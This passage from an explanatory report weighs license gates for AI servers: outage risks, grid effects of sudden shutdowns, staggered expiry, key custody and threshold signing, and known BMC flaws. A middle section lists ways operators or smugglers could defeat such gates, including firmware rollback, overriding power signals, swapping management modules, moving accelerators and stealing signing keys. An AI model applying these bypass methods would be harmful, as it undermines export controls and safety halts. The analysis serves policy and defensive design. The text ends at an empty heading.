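A longer license would not have helped either, because the VMware timeout took effect on a fixed date, whatever the customer's license allowed. The L − r margin protects servers only against issuer outages, and only if the gate works correctly.

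According to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the British mobile network O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services at 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, because of a problem with software from its supplier Ericsson. Ericsson initially identified an expired certificate in that software as the main issue, according to IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018). A certificate is a signed file that identifies the owner of a cryptographic key, usually until a set date.

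The outage lasted nearly 24 hours and affected O2's 25 million customers, as Daffron and Quantrill reported in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018). ITPro's *O2 outage* puts the number at 32 million, which probably includes customers of other companies that use O2's network. O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds in compensation from Ericsson. The same software versions also caused problems on networks in other countries.

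BMCs would probably use certificates to check that they were connecting to the real issuer. If the issuer let its certificate expire, the BMCs could refuse to connect even though the issuer's computers were working. An outage as long as O2's wouldn't stop any server with a 30-day license renewed daily, but it might stop some with a 24-hour license renewed hourly. If the expired certificate were in the BMC firmware, as it was in Ericsson's software, the manufacturer would have to update every BMC, which could take much longer.

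The largest of these incidents by number of machines occurred on July 19, 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for its Windows security software. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes, it crashed more than eight million Windows devices. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March when it released the update.

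Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by July 29, the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete, but it had taken up to ten days.

A faulty gate might be easier or harder to repair than CrowdStrike's software, depending on whether the BMC still works. If it does, an administrator could install a corrected update remotely, even with the host off. But if the faulty update crashed the BMC, the administrator would lose the usual means of remote repair, and technicians might have to visit every server.

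### What a sudden shutdown does to the power grid

A shared false stop could also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Power stations must match their output to demand at every moment. When a large load disappears, they briefly produce too much electricity, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes a July 2024 incident in Virginia and explains that grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station but not for a similar loss of demand. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid. On July 10, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line, according to Power Magazine. Data centers disconnected in response to the voltage disturbance, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts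 of demand at once.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned that data centers and cryptocurrency mines could drop large amounts of load even when the grid's protective equipment handled a fault correctly. NERC announced a separate review of cryptocurrency mines in January 2026.

A larger incident followed on July 22, 2026. After a line failed in Northern Virginia, data centers with a total demand of about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup generators. PJM, which runs the region's grid, called it the largest such event in its history. The first group took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid, which disturbed the voltage and led a second group to disconnect. PJM reduced the output of power stations and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. The grid had no significant reliability problems.

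A license gate would have to stop about 103,000 servers to cause a comparable drop of 1,500 megawatts, if each server used as much power as a DGX B300. It would take somewhat fewer if their cooling equipment also slowed down. The 1,024 servers in the training example would draw about 15 megawatts, so one site of ordinary size is unlikely to cause trouble alone. A firmware fault or a deliberate halt that stopped many large sites in one region might cause trouble.

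The second wave of disconnections in 2026 suggests that if gated servers stopped suddenly and the voltage rose, data centers without a gate might disconnect too. Their backup generators should keep their servers running, but the grid would lose even more load.

Regulators are now writing rules for such sites. On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger incident, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to prepare enforceable standards for "computational loads", which include data centers. The first set is due by December 31, 2026, and PJM expects requirements for staying connected during voltage and frequency disturbances in 2027. NERC has also issued a recommendation on large loads. According to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, it covers any commercial or industrial site whose load could put the grid's reliability at risk, so it would probably apply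 to the largest AI sites with or without a gate.

A requirement to stay connected during a grid disturbance would not prevent the BMC from shutting down a server, because the shutdown would be unrelated to the grid. However, the issuer knows when licenses will expire, so it could warn grid operators in advance, which is not possible with a line fault.

### Staggering the expiry times

If licenses expire at different times, a long issuer outage stops servers gradually. Differences in renewal times already create some of this variation. With a 30-day license renewed daily, servers that renew at random times would stop over the course of the 30th day of an outage. With a 24-hour license renewed hourly, they would all stop within the 24th hour. Renewing more often therefore has the drawback of making licenses expire closer together.

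If the servers drew 1,500 megawatts in total, their load would fall by 25 megawatts a minute under the hourly schedule and by about 1 megawatt a minute under the daily schedule. The issuer could slow the hourly shutdown to about 13 hours, or roughly 2 megawatts a minute, by giving some servers 24-hour licenses and others licenses of up to 36 hours. However, some servers could then run for 12 extra hours after the issuer decided to stop them.

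However, staggered expiry is bad for a training job. If 1,024 servers stopped at random times over a day, one would stop every 84 seconds on average. The first would interrupt the job, and the operator would soon run out of spares. It would be better for all the servers in a job to expire together, after a grace period with warnings and an orderly shutdown, and for different clusters to expire at different times. The issuer would then need to know which servers work together, but some operators may want to keep that private. Very large clusters would still need to power down in stages after saving their work.

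### Backup issuer sites and reserve licenses

Several issuer sites would protect against a fire, power failure or broken network connection at any one of them. If each of two sites is offline 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are offline only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Most of that benefit disappears if both sites run the same software or use certificates that expire on the same day. In O2's case, one expired certificate affected networks in several countries.

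Using different software at each site would reduce the shared risk, but the software would cost more to build and test. The sites must also share their decisions, or an operator refused by one could apply to the other. If the connection between them fails, each site must either keep renewing licenses from an old list or stop renewing them. Each site with a signing key is another target for someone who wants to issue false licenses or shut servers down.

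The operator could instead hold a reserve license for emergencies, but this would be no better than issuing a longer license. A seven-day reserve behind a 24-hour license would keep a server running through an issuer outage of almost eight days. It would also let a server that the issuer had cut off run for up to eight days, just as an eight-day license would.

An independent custodian could hold the reserves and release them only during a confirmed outage. Outside an outage, a server the issuer had cut off would still stop within 24 hours. The custodian would need an up-to-date list of refused servers, and operators would have to trust a second organization. If licenses were tied to random numbers, the custodian would also need its own signing key.

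### Staged firmware updates

Extra licenses cannot repair faulty firmware. The main protection is to update a few servers first and wait before updating the rest. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had gone to only 1% of the devices it crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. A manufacturer might update 1% of its gated servers, wait a week, update another 10%, and wait again before finishing. The first group should include every supported board design and should restart both the BMC and the host, because a fault in the startup check might otherwise stay hidden.

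Normal use would not have exposed VMware's timeout before August 12, however many customers had installed the update. To find that kind of fault, testers have to move the clock or hour counter forward on test machines and see what happens when each license, certificate and grace period runs out. They should test both running and powered-off servers.

The manufacturer also needs a way to undo a broken update, but rollback protection can prevent this. The manufacturer could leave the rollback counter unchanged until the last group of servers had run the new firmware safely. But if the update fixes a flaw in the gate, dishonest operators could keep using the old version in the meantime. The two one-week waits in this example would give them at least two extra weeks.

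## How easily could an operator get around the gate, and would a lock in the chip hold better?

An operator with physical possession of a server could probably defeat a license gate in the BMC for a small fraction of the server's price. The most direct way would be to move the accelerators to a server without a gate. A lock inside each accelerator would move with it, but the strongest published design requires new chips, and nobody has built it.

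Opening one server would do little damage to export controls or a halt, so the difficulty of opening thousands matters more. In his 2025 paper on off-switches, Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, which is at least 1,250 servers at eight chips per server.

### Six ways around a gate on the board

Nobody has attacked a BMC license gate on an AI server, because none is known to exist. The ratings in this table are estimates based on similar systems.

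| Way around the gate | Skill and cost | Does it scale to thousands of servers? | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never install the gated firmware | None | Yes | Install the gate at the factory |
| Replace or roll back the firmware | An expert to find a flaw, little after that | Yes, once someone shares a working method | Root of trust and rollback protection |
| Override the board's power control | An electronics technician for each server | Partly, because the labor grows with the number of servers | Put the decision in a part the host needs in order to boot |
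| Swap the management module | A compatible module and a short visit to each server | Yes, if ungated modules are available | Make the host's board authenticate the module |
| Move the accelerators | Technicians and an ungated server | Yes | Pair the accelerators with a board, or lock the accelerators themselves |
| Obtain the signing key | Espionage or a corrupt insider | Yes, to every server that trusts the key | Require several key holders and use different keys for different batches |

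A manufacturer could offer gated firmware for servers it sold years ago, but owners would gain nothing by installing it. It could bundle the gate with security fixes, or refuse warranty repairs to owners who keep the old firmware, but neither would work well on smuggled servers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so their operators have no official support to lose. An update would therefore reach cooperative owners first and might never reach the rest.

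If a server already has a gate, the operator could try to get unapproved firmware past the signature check. In 2025, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described a flaw that let attackers bypass this check on its BMCs. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that researchers later bypassed a patch as well. Finding such a flaw takes an expert, but others can then reuse the method on every server with the same weakness.

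The manufacturer would release a fix, but dishonest operators would not install it. The issuer could refuse to license any server that cannot attest to current firmware, but this has no effect on a server that no longer checks for a license. If a separate chip made the final decision, as Intel's firmware-checking chip could, the attacker would need a second flaw. Protected counters and random numbers deal with the related problems of license reuse and clock tampering.

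An operator could also leave the firmware alone and override the circuits it controls. The BMC sends its decision to the power circuits as an ordinary electrical signal. Unlike a license, the signal has no signature, so the circuits cannot verify that it came from the BMC. Someone would have to work out the method for each board design, and a technician would have to alter each server. If that took two hours per server, ten technicians could finish 1,250 servers in about six weeks. The two hours are a guess, but even ten hours of labor would add little to the price of an AI server.

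Swapping the management module could be easier still, because the DC-SCM standard makes the module replaceable. On some designs, the module can authenticate the host's board before letting it start. A license gate also needs the board to reject any module it cannot authenticate. Otherwise, the operator could bypass the gate by installing a compatible module with ungated firmware.

An operator with a stolen license-signing key could get around the gate without touching the hardware. Petrie warns that a thief could create unlimited valid licenses. He recommends requiring several independent parties to use the key together, and giving different batches of chips different keys. With 100 equal batches, one stolen key would work on 1% of the machines. Replacing a stolen key is difficult because the manufacturer would have to update the firmware to reject it, and the operators who benefit from the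 theft would not install the update.

### Moving the accelerators

An operator with a locked server still has its accelerators, which are the scarce part and account for nearly all of its value. NVIDIA's H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on black-market sites in China in 2025, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, so eight would cost $360,000 to $424,000. The rest of the server is mostly processors, memory, fans and power supplies, which are much easier to obtain.

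An operator could get around the gate by moving the accelerators to a server without one, leaving the gated BMC in the old server. Some accelerators are plug-in cards that fit many ordinary servers. In an HGX server, the eight GPUs share a baseboard, so the operator could move them all together. Several manufacturers build servers around these baseboards, although the new host would need suitable power, cooling and firmware.

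Smugglers reportedly do similar work already. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who described how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained several thousand of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. By their account, the chips first went to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, and smugglers then dismantled the servers and imported them to China in pieces. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that NVIDIA or its partners had installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia, and that dealers reassembled them in China.

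NVIDIA said it had no evidence of the sham data centers in this account. If the account is accurate, the same crews could put the accelerators into ungated servers with little extra effort. They would need 500 such servers for 4,000 chips.

China's repair trade is firmer evidence that people can handle these chips without NVIDIA's help. The owners of two repair companies in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies in China repair NVIDIA's AI chips. One of the two repairs up to 500 chips a month and the other up to 200. The larger one has a room of 256 servers where it imitates customers' data centers to test its repairs, so it probably has spare hosts for running accelerators that arrive without their original servers.

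In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), GamersNexus found independent repairers who salvage chips from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify the hardware to have more memory than NVIDIA's own versions. It also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies. Moving a complete baseboard should be easier than moving a chip from one board to another.

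Repair prices give a rough idea of what a move might cost. The larger Shenzhen company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU. At that price, moving eight GPUs would cost 80,000 to 160,000 yuan, or about 3% to 5% of the 3 million yuan that Chinese traders asked for a server with eight B200 chips. This probably overstates the labor cost, because working GPUs don't need fault-finding, but it leaves out the cost of the new host. The operator could reduce that cost by reusing the old host's memory and drives.

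Capacity would not be much of an obstacle either. If the two Shenzhen companies did nothing else, they could move 700 GPUs a month, enough for about 88 servers, and would need a little over 14 months to move 10,000. Operators could also hire other companies or train their own technicians.

Some accelerators are smuggled without a server, so a gate on a server's board would have no effect on them. For example, Fortune (2026) describes a U.S. case involving an alleged attempt to smuggle 50 separate H200 GPUs.

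### Do integrated racks make the move harder?

NVIDIA's newer rack systems are less modular. A GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, and each tray has host processors on the same boards as its GPUs. An operator cannot simply put these GPUs into an ordinary server. In practice, the operator would have to obtain ungated trays or boards, or have someone design a new board for the GPUs. To work as they did before, the GPUs would also need the rack's cooling, power supply and high-speed switches.

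The rack's design makes moving the accelerators more expensive, but the operator could leave them in place and attack the gate in each tray instead. Because a tray holds four GPUs, freeing 10,000 of them would take 2,500 jobs, compared with 1,250 at eight GPUs per job. That doubles the labor cost, which was low to begin with. If the trays have replaceable management modules or exposed power controls, the rack's design gives the gate little extra protection.

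Even a full rack can end up in China. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 that Bloomberg found in Chinese loan filings. A company had pledged the rack, installed at a Shanghai data center, as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The filings included the serial number, and a public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it.

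Gigabyte began checking whether a rack found in Shanghai was one it had sold to a customer in Malaysia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). It then matched the serial numbers to a shipment from late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained how the rack reached Shanghai, so it may have traveled whole or in parts.

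Smugglers can also avoid racks. The DeepSeek operation reportedly relied on eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain. NVIDIA still sells recent chips in this form, including in the DGX B300, so smugglers could use these servers to get around a gate that depended on racks being hard to dismantle.

A BMC gate could at least help the issuer notice missing accelerators. If each license request included a signed list of the server's GPUs, the issuer would see at the next renewal that eight had disappeared. An operator could hide this by leaving the empty server off, but the issuer could then ask why the operator had stopped renewing that server's license. By then, the GPUs might have been running elsewhere for weeks.

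### Pairing accelerators with a board

The manufacturer could instead make the accelerators refuse to work outside their own server. The following version of pairing is an extrapolation from existing attestation methods:

1. The manufacturer gives each server board a private key and stores the matching public key in that server's accelerators.
2. At startup, each accelerator sends the board a new random number.
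3. The board's root of trust signs the number, along with a statement that the server has approved firmware and a valid license.
4. The accelerator checks the signature and computes only if it came from the right board.

Each board needs its own key. If accelerators accepted any board with the same manufacturer's key, an attacker who extracted it from one board could imitate an approved board in thousands of servers. With separate keys, extracting one would unlock only the eight GPUs paired with that board.

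The closest published proposal that Ansari covers is the "Fixed Set", which would allow fast communication only among a chosen group of chips and slow their connections to any others. This would restrict the building of large clusters, but a chip moved out of its group could still compute alone. Ansari rates such limits as speculative when built into chips. He also cites progress in training methods that need less communication, which would make the limits less effective.

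Pairing would complicate ordinary repairs. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. A site with 8,000 GPUs would therefore have about 1,600 to 4,000 repairs a year, or roughly 4 to 11 a day. Whenever a technician installed a replacement, someone would have to authorize a new pairing. If the technician could do this alone, a smuggler could too, but requiring the issuer's approval might leave the replacement idle until the approval arrived.

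For pairing to work, the accelerator must be able to refuse to compute, so it also needs a lock of its own. The designer could then have it check the license directly. Keeping the board involved still has practical advantages, because the server needs only one license and the BMC can handle the network connection and count the hours. But the accelerator has to trust the board's statement, so an attacker who took control of the board's root of trust could make it report a valid license that did not exist.

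### Checking the license in the accelerator's firmware

The license check in Petrie's 2024 design runs in the accelerator's own firmware, so it would move with the accelerator to another server. A company could also sell or repair the rest of the server without pairing anything again.

The firmware gate shares some weaknesses with a BMC gate. Owners of existing chips could decline the update, and a flaw in the signature check could let an attacker install firmware without the gate. An operator could also attack the chip physically, and Petrie acknowledges in his later paper that sophisticated attacks of this kind might defeat a firmware-based lock at a single point of failure.

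Existing accelerator security leaves open whether a lock in the chip would hold better. Ansari notes that NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for cloud services, where the customers sharing a machine do not trust one another. He quotes RAND's finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." An operator whose license has expired has a reason to attack its own chips, which a cloud company normally does not.

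A physical attack on an accelerator would still take more skill than rehousing a baseboard, and would put an expensive chip at risk. Some attackers could interfere with the chip's power supply to disrupt a security check, or measure its power use to learn a secret. According to Ansari, well-resourced groups can buy the equipment for such attacks but would probably use it selectively.

### Petrie's security blocks

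Petrie's 2025 design would spread the lock across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each is responsible for a simple operation that the chip needs. One block might send data left or right according to the first bit of its address. It would do this only while it had a recent license. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block starts with no usage allowance and generates a 128-bit random number.
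2. Other circuits collect these numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license for each number and returns it to the owner.
4. The block checks that the license fits its number and that the signature matches a public key built permanently into its circuits. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The block deducts one unit for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops, and any computation that depends on it fails.

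The circuits that carry requests and licenses need little protection, because the block checks everything it receives. The main version also stores no secrets that an attacker could extract. An attacker could reuse an old license only if its random number came up again. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

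Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

With so many blocks, an attacker must defeat most or all of them without damaging the chip. If an attack on one block worked 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker who had to defeat 1,000 blocks would succeed about once in 23,000 tries (0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.000043). The number of blocks would also make it difficult to physically edit the circuits. Recent chips have features smaller than most common editing tools can resolve, and Petrie would place the security circuits so close to the ones they control that a mistake could ruin the chip.

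The attempts would not be independent if all the blocks had the same flaw. A mistake in the signature check could open every block on every chip. An attacker might also find computations that avoid the blocks. Petrie recommends mixing different types of block on the same chip and inspecting the layout to make sure every useful path passes through several blocks.

One alternative uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy. Each request specifies 50 of them, which the license must contain. After 100 licenses, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half of the bits, and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next license. If the block allowed one guess per second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year.

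### What it would take to build the blocks

Nobody has made a chip with these blocks, and the design cannot protect chips already sold. Leading accelerator companies would have to add it to a future generation, which typically takes years to design and manufacture. Replacing older accelerators would take longer still.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough, because protection against power measurements and deliberate electrical disturbances would need additional circuits. Larger blocks might still be acceptable. Even if each were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use about 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The extra design and testing would probably matter more to manufacturers than the space.

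More blocks also create more opportunities for a false stop. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and one failure were enough to stop a chip, about 1% of chips would stop each year. For a server with eight chips, the yearly risk of a stop would be about 8%. In the 1,024-server training example, that would increase interruptions by about 10%. Designers could reduce the risk by letting a chip tolerate a few failed blocks, but this would make an attack easier.

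Secure, isolated sites may also worry that someone could hide stolen information in the random numbers sent out, since it would look like random data. Petrie estimates that sending these numbers would require about 10 kilobytes of data per chip, which is very little for a network.

The design does not have to be impossible to defeat. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. If the project spent its whole budget unlocking 10,000 chips, each would cost $100,000 to unlock, about twice the 2025 black-market price of an H100. Buying ungated chips would make more sense while they remained available. But if the project found a method that worked on a million chips, the cost would fall to $1,000 each.

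The controls in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* would also require new chips. They could make a false stop less harmful by slowing the chip instead of disabling it. But the paper assumes that an attacker with physical access cannot alter the chip's circuits, so its simulations don't show how well the controls would resist tampering.

### Sealed enclosures and visible tampering

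The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees relies mainly on a sealed enclosure to protect the AI chip. A second processor inside the enclosure checks the instructions and data going in and out. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of blocks across a chip, but it creates a single point of failure. The effect on performance is unknown.

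The proposal's developers expect early versions to compromise on security, and reaching a high standard of physical protection could take several years. If the lock disabled chips permanently, a faulty sensor could destroy an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a new license can restore a server after most other false stops.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible or measurable signs that someone has opened it, but doesn't have to stop them. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material. Seals could also help a BMC gate, because an inspector could see whether someone had opened the server, replaced the management module or removed the accelerators.

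Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the servers. If an operator had opened 5% of its 1,250 servers, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the seals are hard to copy and that the inspectors can choose which servers to check. Seals offer little protection once smugglers have taken the servers somewhere inspectors cannot go.

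### Comparing the three locations

The gate could be in the BMC, in the accelerator's firmware or in the accelerator's circuits. The entries below combine published estimates with judgments.

| | BMC gate | Accelerator firmware gate | In-silicon gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Perhaps months where the BMC already controls power; longer if the board needs changes | Petrie's guess was three to six months; CNAS expected 18 months to four years for adequate security | Years to design and manufacture, then about four more to spread widely |
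| Hardware already sold | Servers with suitable wiring, if their owners install the update | Chips with enough protected memory, if their owners install the update | None |
| Cost of bypass | Low, especially if the accelerators can move | Moderate; an unpatched flaw could make it low | Potentially high, but untested |
| Harm from a false stop | The whole server, including ordinary work | One accelerator and any job that needs it | The same, but an update may not repair a faulty circuit |

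An accelerator firmware gate could also be delivered as an update, so the main advantage of the BMC gate is that server manufacturers could build much of it without the chipmaker's help. Pairing would remove this advantage because the chipmaker would have to change the accelerators.

A false stop is easier to contain when the check is in the accelerator, because the host can keep doing other work.

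Using several gates would make a bypass harder only if the operator had to defeat each one separately. A BMC gate adds nothing once the operator moves the accelerators to an ungated server. An accelerator gate would still work there, so it would provide most of the protection even if both were present. A second gate would also add another possible cause of false stops for honest operators.

### Resellers, smugglers and states

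A BMC gate would probably work best against a reseller that doesn't check what buyers intend to do with its servers. Gigabyte already requires customers to promise in writing that they won't send its servers to unauthorized destinations. But TechSpot points out that the company relies largely on paperwork, and that serial numbers often reveal a diversion only after it has happened. With a gate, an unapproved buyer's server would stop when its license ran out. A buyer who wanted a working server and a warranty would have good reason to check the license before paying.

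The gate would be much weaker against a smuggling network, which could first try to keep getting licenses. If a front company in Malaysia bought the server, it could keep requesting licenses and forward them to Shanghai. The issuer can tell from the random numbers that a request is recent, but not where the server is, so it would need location checks or inspections to notice the deception.

A gate would most inconvenience smugglers who trade in complete machines. Fortune describes an alleged attempt to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers, and an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company. Supermicro's cofounder, whom prosecutors accuse of leading that scheme, has pleaded not guilty. If the issuer stopped renewing the licenses, smugglers could move the accelerators to replacement hosts. Operations on this scale could presumably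 pay for the hosts and technicians. The gate might delay them by weeks and slightly reduce the price of the machines, but it probably wouldn't stop the trade.

A BMC gate could be a minor engineering problem for a determined state. The state could order replacement modules or entire host boards from its own manufacturers, and its intelligence services could try to steal the signing key. Restricted chips can also reach state-owned companies. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports one such discovery and NVIDIA's response that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket".

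A lock built into the chip would be harder to get around. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. He sees more danger in a state secretly changing the chip during design or manufacturing, because the change would then appear in an entire production run. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

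Ansari's argument about scale does not apply to a BMC gate, because a state can mass-produce host boards. Seals and unannounced visits might reveal that the state had replaced the boards, if it had agreed to a halt and allowed inspections. Without inspections, it could move the accelerators to new hosts as fast as its factories could supply them.

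## Who would hold the keys, and could the power to shut servers down be misused?

A license gate gives whoever issues the licenses power over machines that other people own. Its designers mostly don't specify who that should be. Petrie leaves the question outside the scope of his 2025 paper, though he mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. O'Gara and colleagues refer to a "license provider" acting under national regulation or company policy.

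### Four possible issuers

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligent AI, says the company that sells the chips would grant permissions by default, though other arrangements are possible. Petrie argued in 2024 that chip makers should probably not decide, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. A refusal could also cost them a sale. They might also be tempted to stop licensing old chips in order to sell more new ones.

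*Server makers* are the most convenient issuers for a BMC gate, because they control the BMC's firmware and know who bought each machine. But they too earn money from questionable buyers, and U.S. prosecutors accuse Supermicro's cofounder of leading a smuggling scheme, which he denies. If each server maker licensed its own machines, smugglers could buy from the least careful one.

*Regulators.* A regulator earns nothing from sales, but its government may want to use licenses for other purposes. In April 2025, the United States blocked sales of NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with U.S. export rules, and then lifted the block in July. Those policy changes affected only sales, but with a license gate, a similar change could stop chips that customers already owned. Officials might also refuse too many licenses, because the public would blame them for approving a smuggler, while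 the operator would bear the losses from a wrongful refusal.

An international body would be the best key holder for a halt, since few countries would let a rival's regulator license their servers. Its members would probably seek leniency for their own companies and strictness for everyone else's. If they could not agree on renewing licenses, servers would stop even though no one had voted for that. No such body exists, and Ansari describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

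### Three powers that different organizations could hold

Running a gate involves signing licenses, signing BMC firmware and delivering licenses to servers. One organization could do all three, or several could divide the work.

| Power | How its holder could misuse it | What limits the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Signing licenses | License a smuggler or refuse an honest operator | Cannot change the BMC's firmware |
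| Signing BMC firmware | Remove the gate, change the issuer or add a hidden shutdown command | Operators can decline an update |
| Delivering licenses | Delay licenses or learn who runs which servers | Cannot forge licenses, and operators can use another route |

In Petrie's 2024 proposal, the regulator signs licenses and the chip maker distributes them. The chip maker therefore can't approve a license by accident, and the regulator has less infrastructure to run.

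Delivering licenses is the least dangerous of the three powers. The BMC checks the signature regardless of how the license arrives, so if the delivery service failed or withheld a license, the regulator could email the same file.

The power to sign firmware is the most dangerous. The firmware contains the public key that determines whose licenses the BMC accepts, so whoever signs the firmware can replace the issuer. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to insert a backdoor. Today, an operator who distrusts an update can choose not to install it. But if the issuer licensed only servers with current firmware, as it might to close security holes, the operator would have to install the update or lose the use of the server. The BMC could require a second signature on new firmware, from an independent reviewer.

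### Two signatures out of three

Threshold signing divides a signing key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. For example, a regulator, an industry association and an independent trustee could each hold one share, and any two could issue a license together.

For example, suppose the private key is the number 7, hidden in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, whose slope was chosen at random. The three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses *x* = 0 at 7. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross *x* = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. In these systems, each holder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that the BMC can check with a single public key, so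 the private key is never put back together.

If each share had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least two being stolen that year would be about 0.03%. If one share were lost, the other two holders could still sign.

The number of signatures required also determines how many holders can block a license:

| Rule | Holders needed to issue a false license | Holders needed to block all licenses |
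|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |

Petrie suggests that each license could require signatures from every regulator in a group, or from only a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If all of them must sign, a thief has to steal every key, but any one regulator can shut down every server by not signing.

Two-of-three signing does not help if two holders conspire, or if one government can give orders to both. It does little against shared mistakes. If all three holders rely on the same sales records, a wrong serial number could lead two holders to refuse an honest operator. It also does not stop an attacker who bypasses the check in the BMC's firmware.

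An attacker might want to destroy the keys instead of using them. Petrie points out that chips would be permanently disabled if nobody could sign licenses anymore. He recommends encrypted backups in several places and specialized hardware for storing keys. A BMC gate would be easier to recover than his chip design, which has the public key built into its circuits, because the server maker could issue firmware with a new key. With the 90-day sample license, the maker would have at least 37 days to issue it before the first entitled server stopped.

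### What attackers can already do through a BMC

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, that let a remote attacker take full administrative control without a password. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the attacker could then control the server, install malicious software beneath the operating system, alter firmware, or permanently damage the hardware by raising its voltage. An attacker might also force thousands of servers on one management network to restart endlessly, and operators would have to go to the machines to stop it.

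SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices from companies that include Dell, Gigabyte, Lenovo and NVIDIA. That figure covers the whole product line, but Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. It found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems exposed to the internet. AMI had a fix ready, but each server maker still had to deliver it to customers.

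CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, citing evidence that attackers were using it. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

In April 2026, Cisco fixed ten flaws in the management controller of its servers. The worst let a remote attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's, and log in as that user, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). Nobody was known to be exploiting the flaws at the time. In July, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw* that researchers had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the open internet with a weakness that had been public since 2013.

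In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented the broadest findings so far. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most still without a fix. Some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login that needed no password. Moore also surveyed BMCs in use. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, 54% of the 86,000 he found on the internet had at least one of the flaws, and 29% of about 120,000 inside company networks had a critical one. Many of the flaws work only for someone who has already logged in, so these percentages overstate how many servers a stranger could take over.

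### Would a license gate add to the danger?

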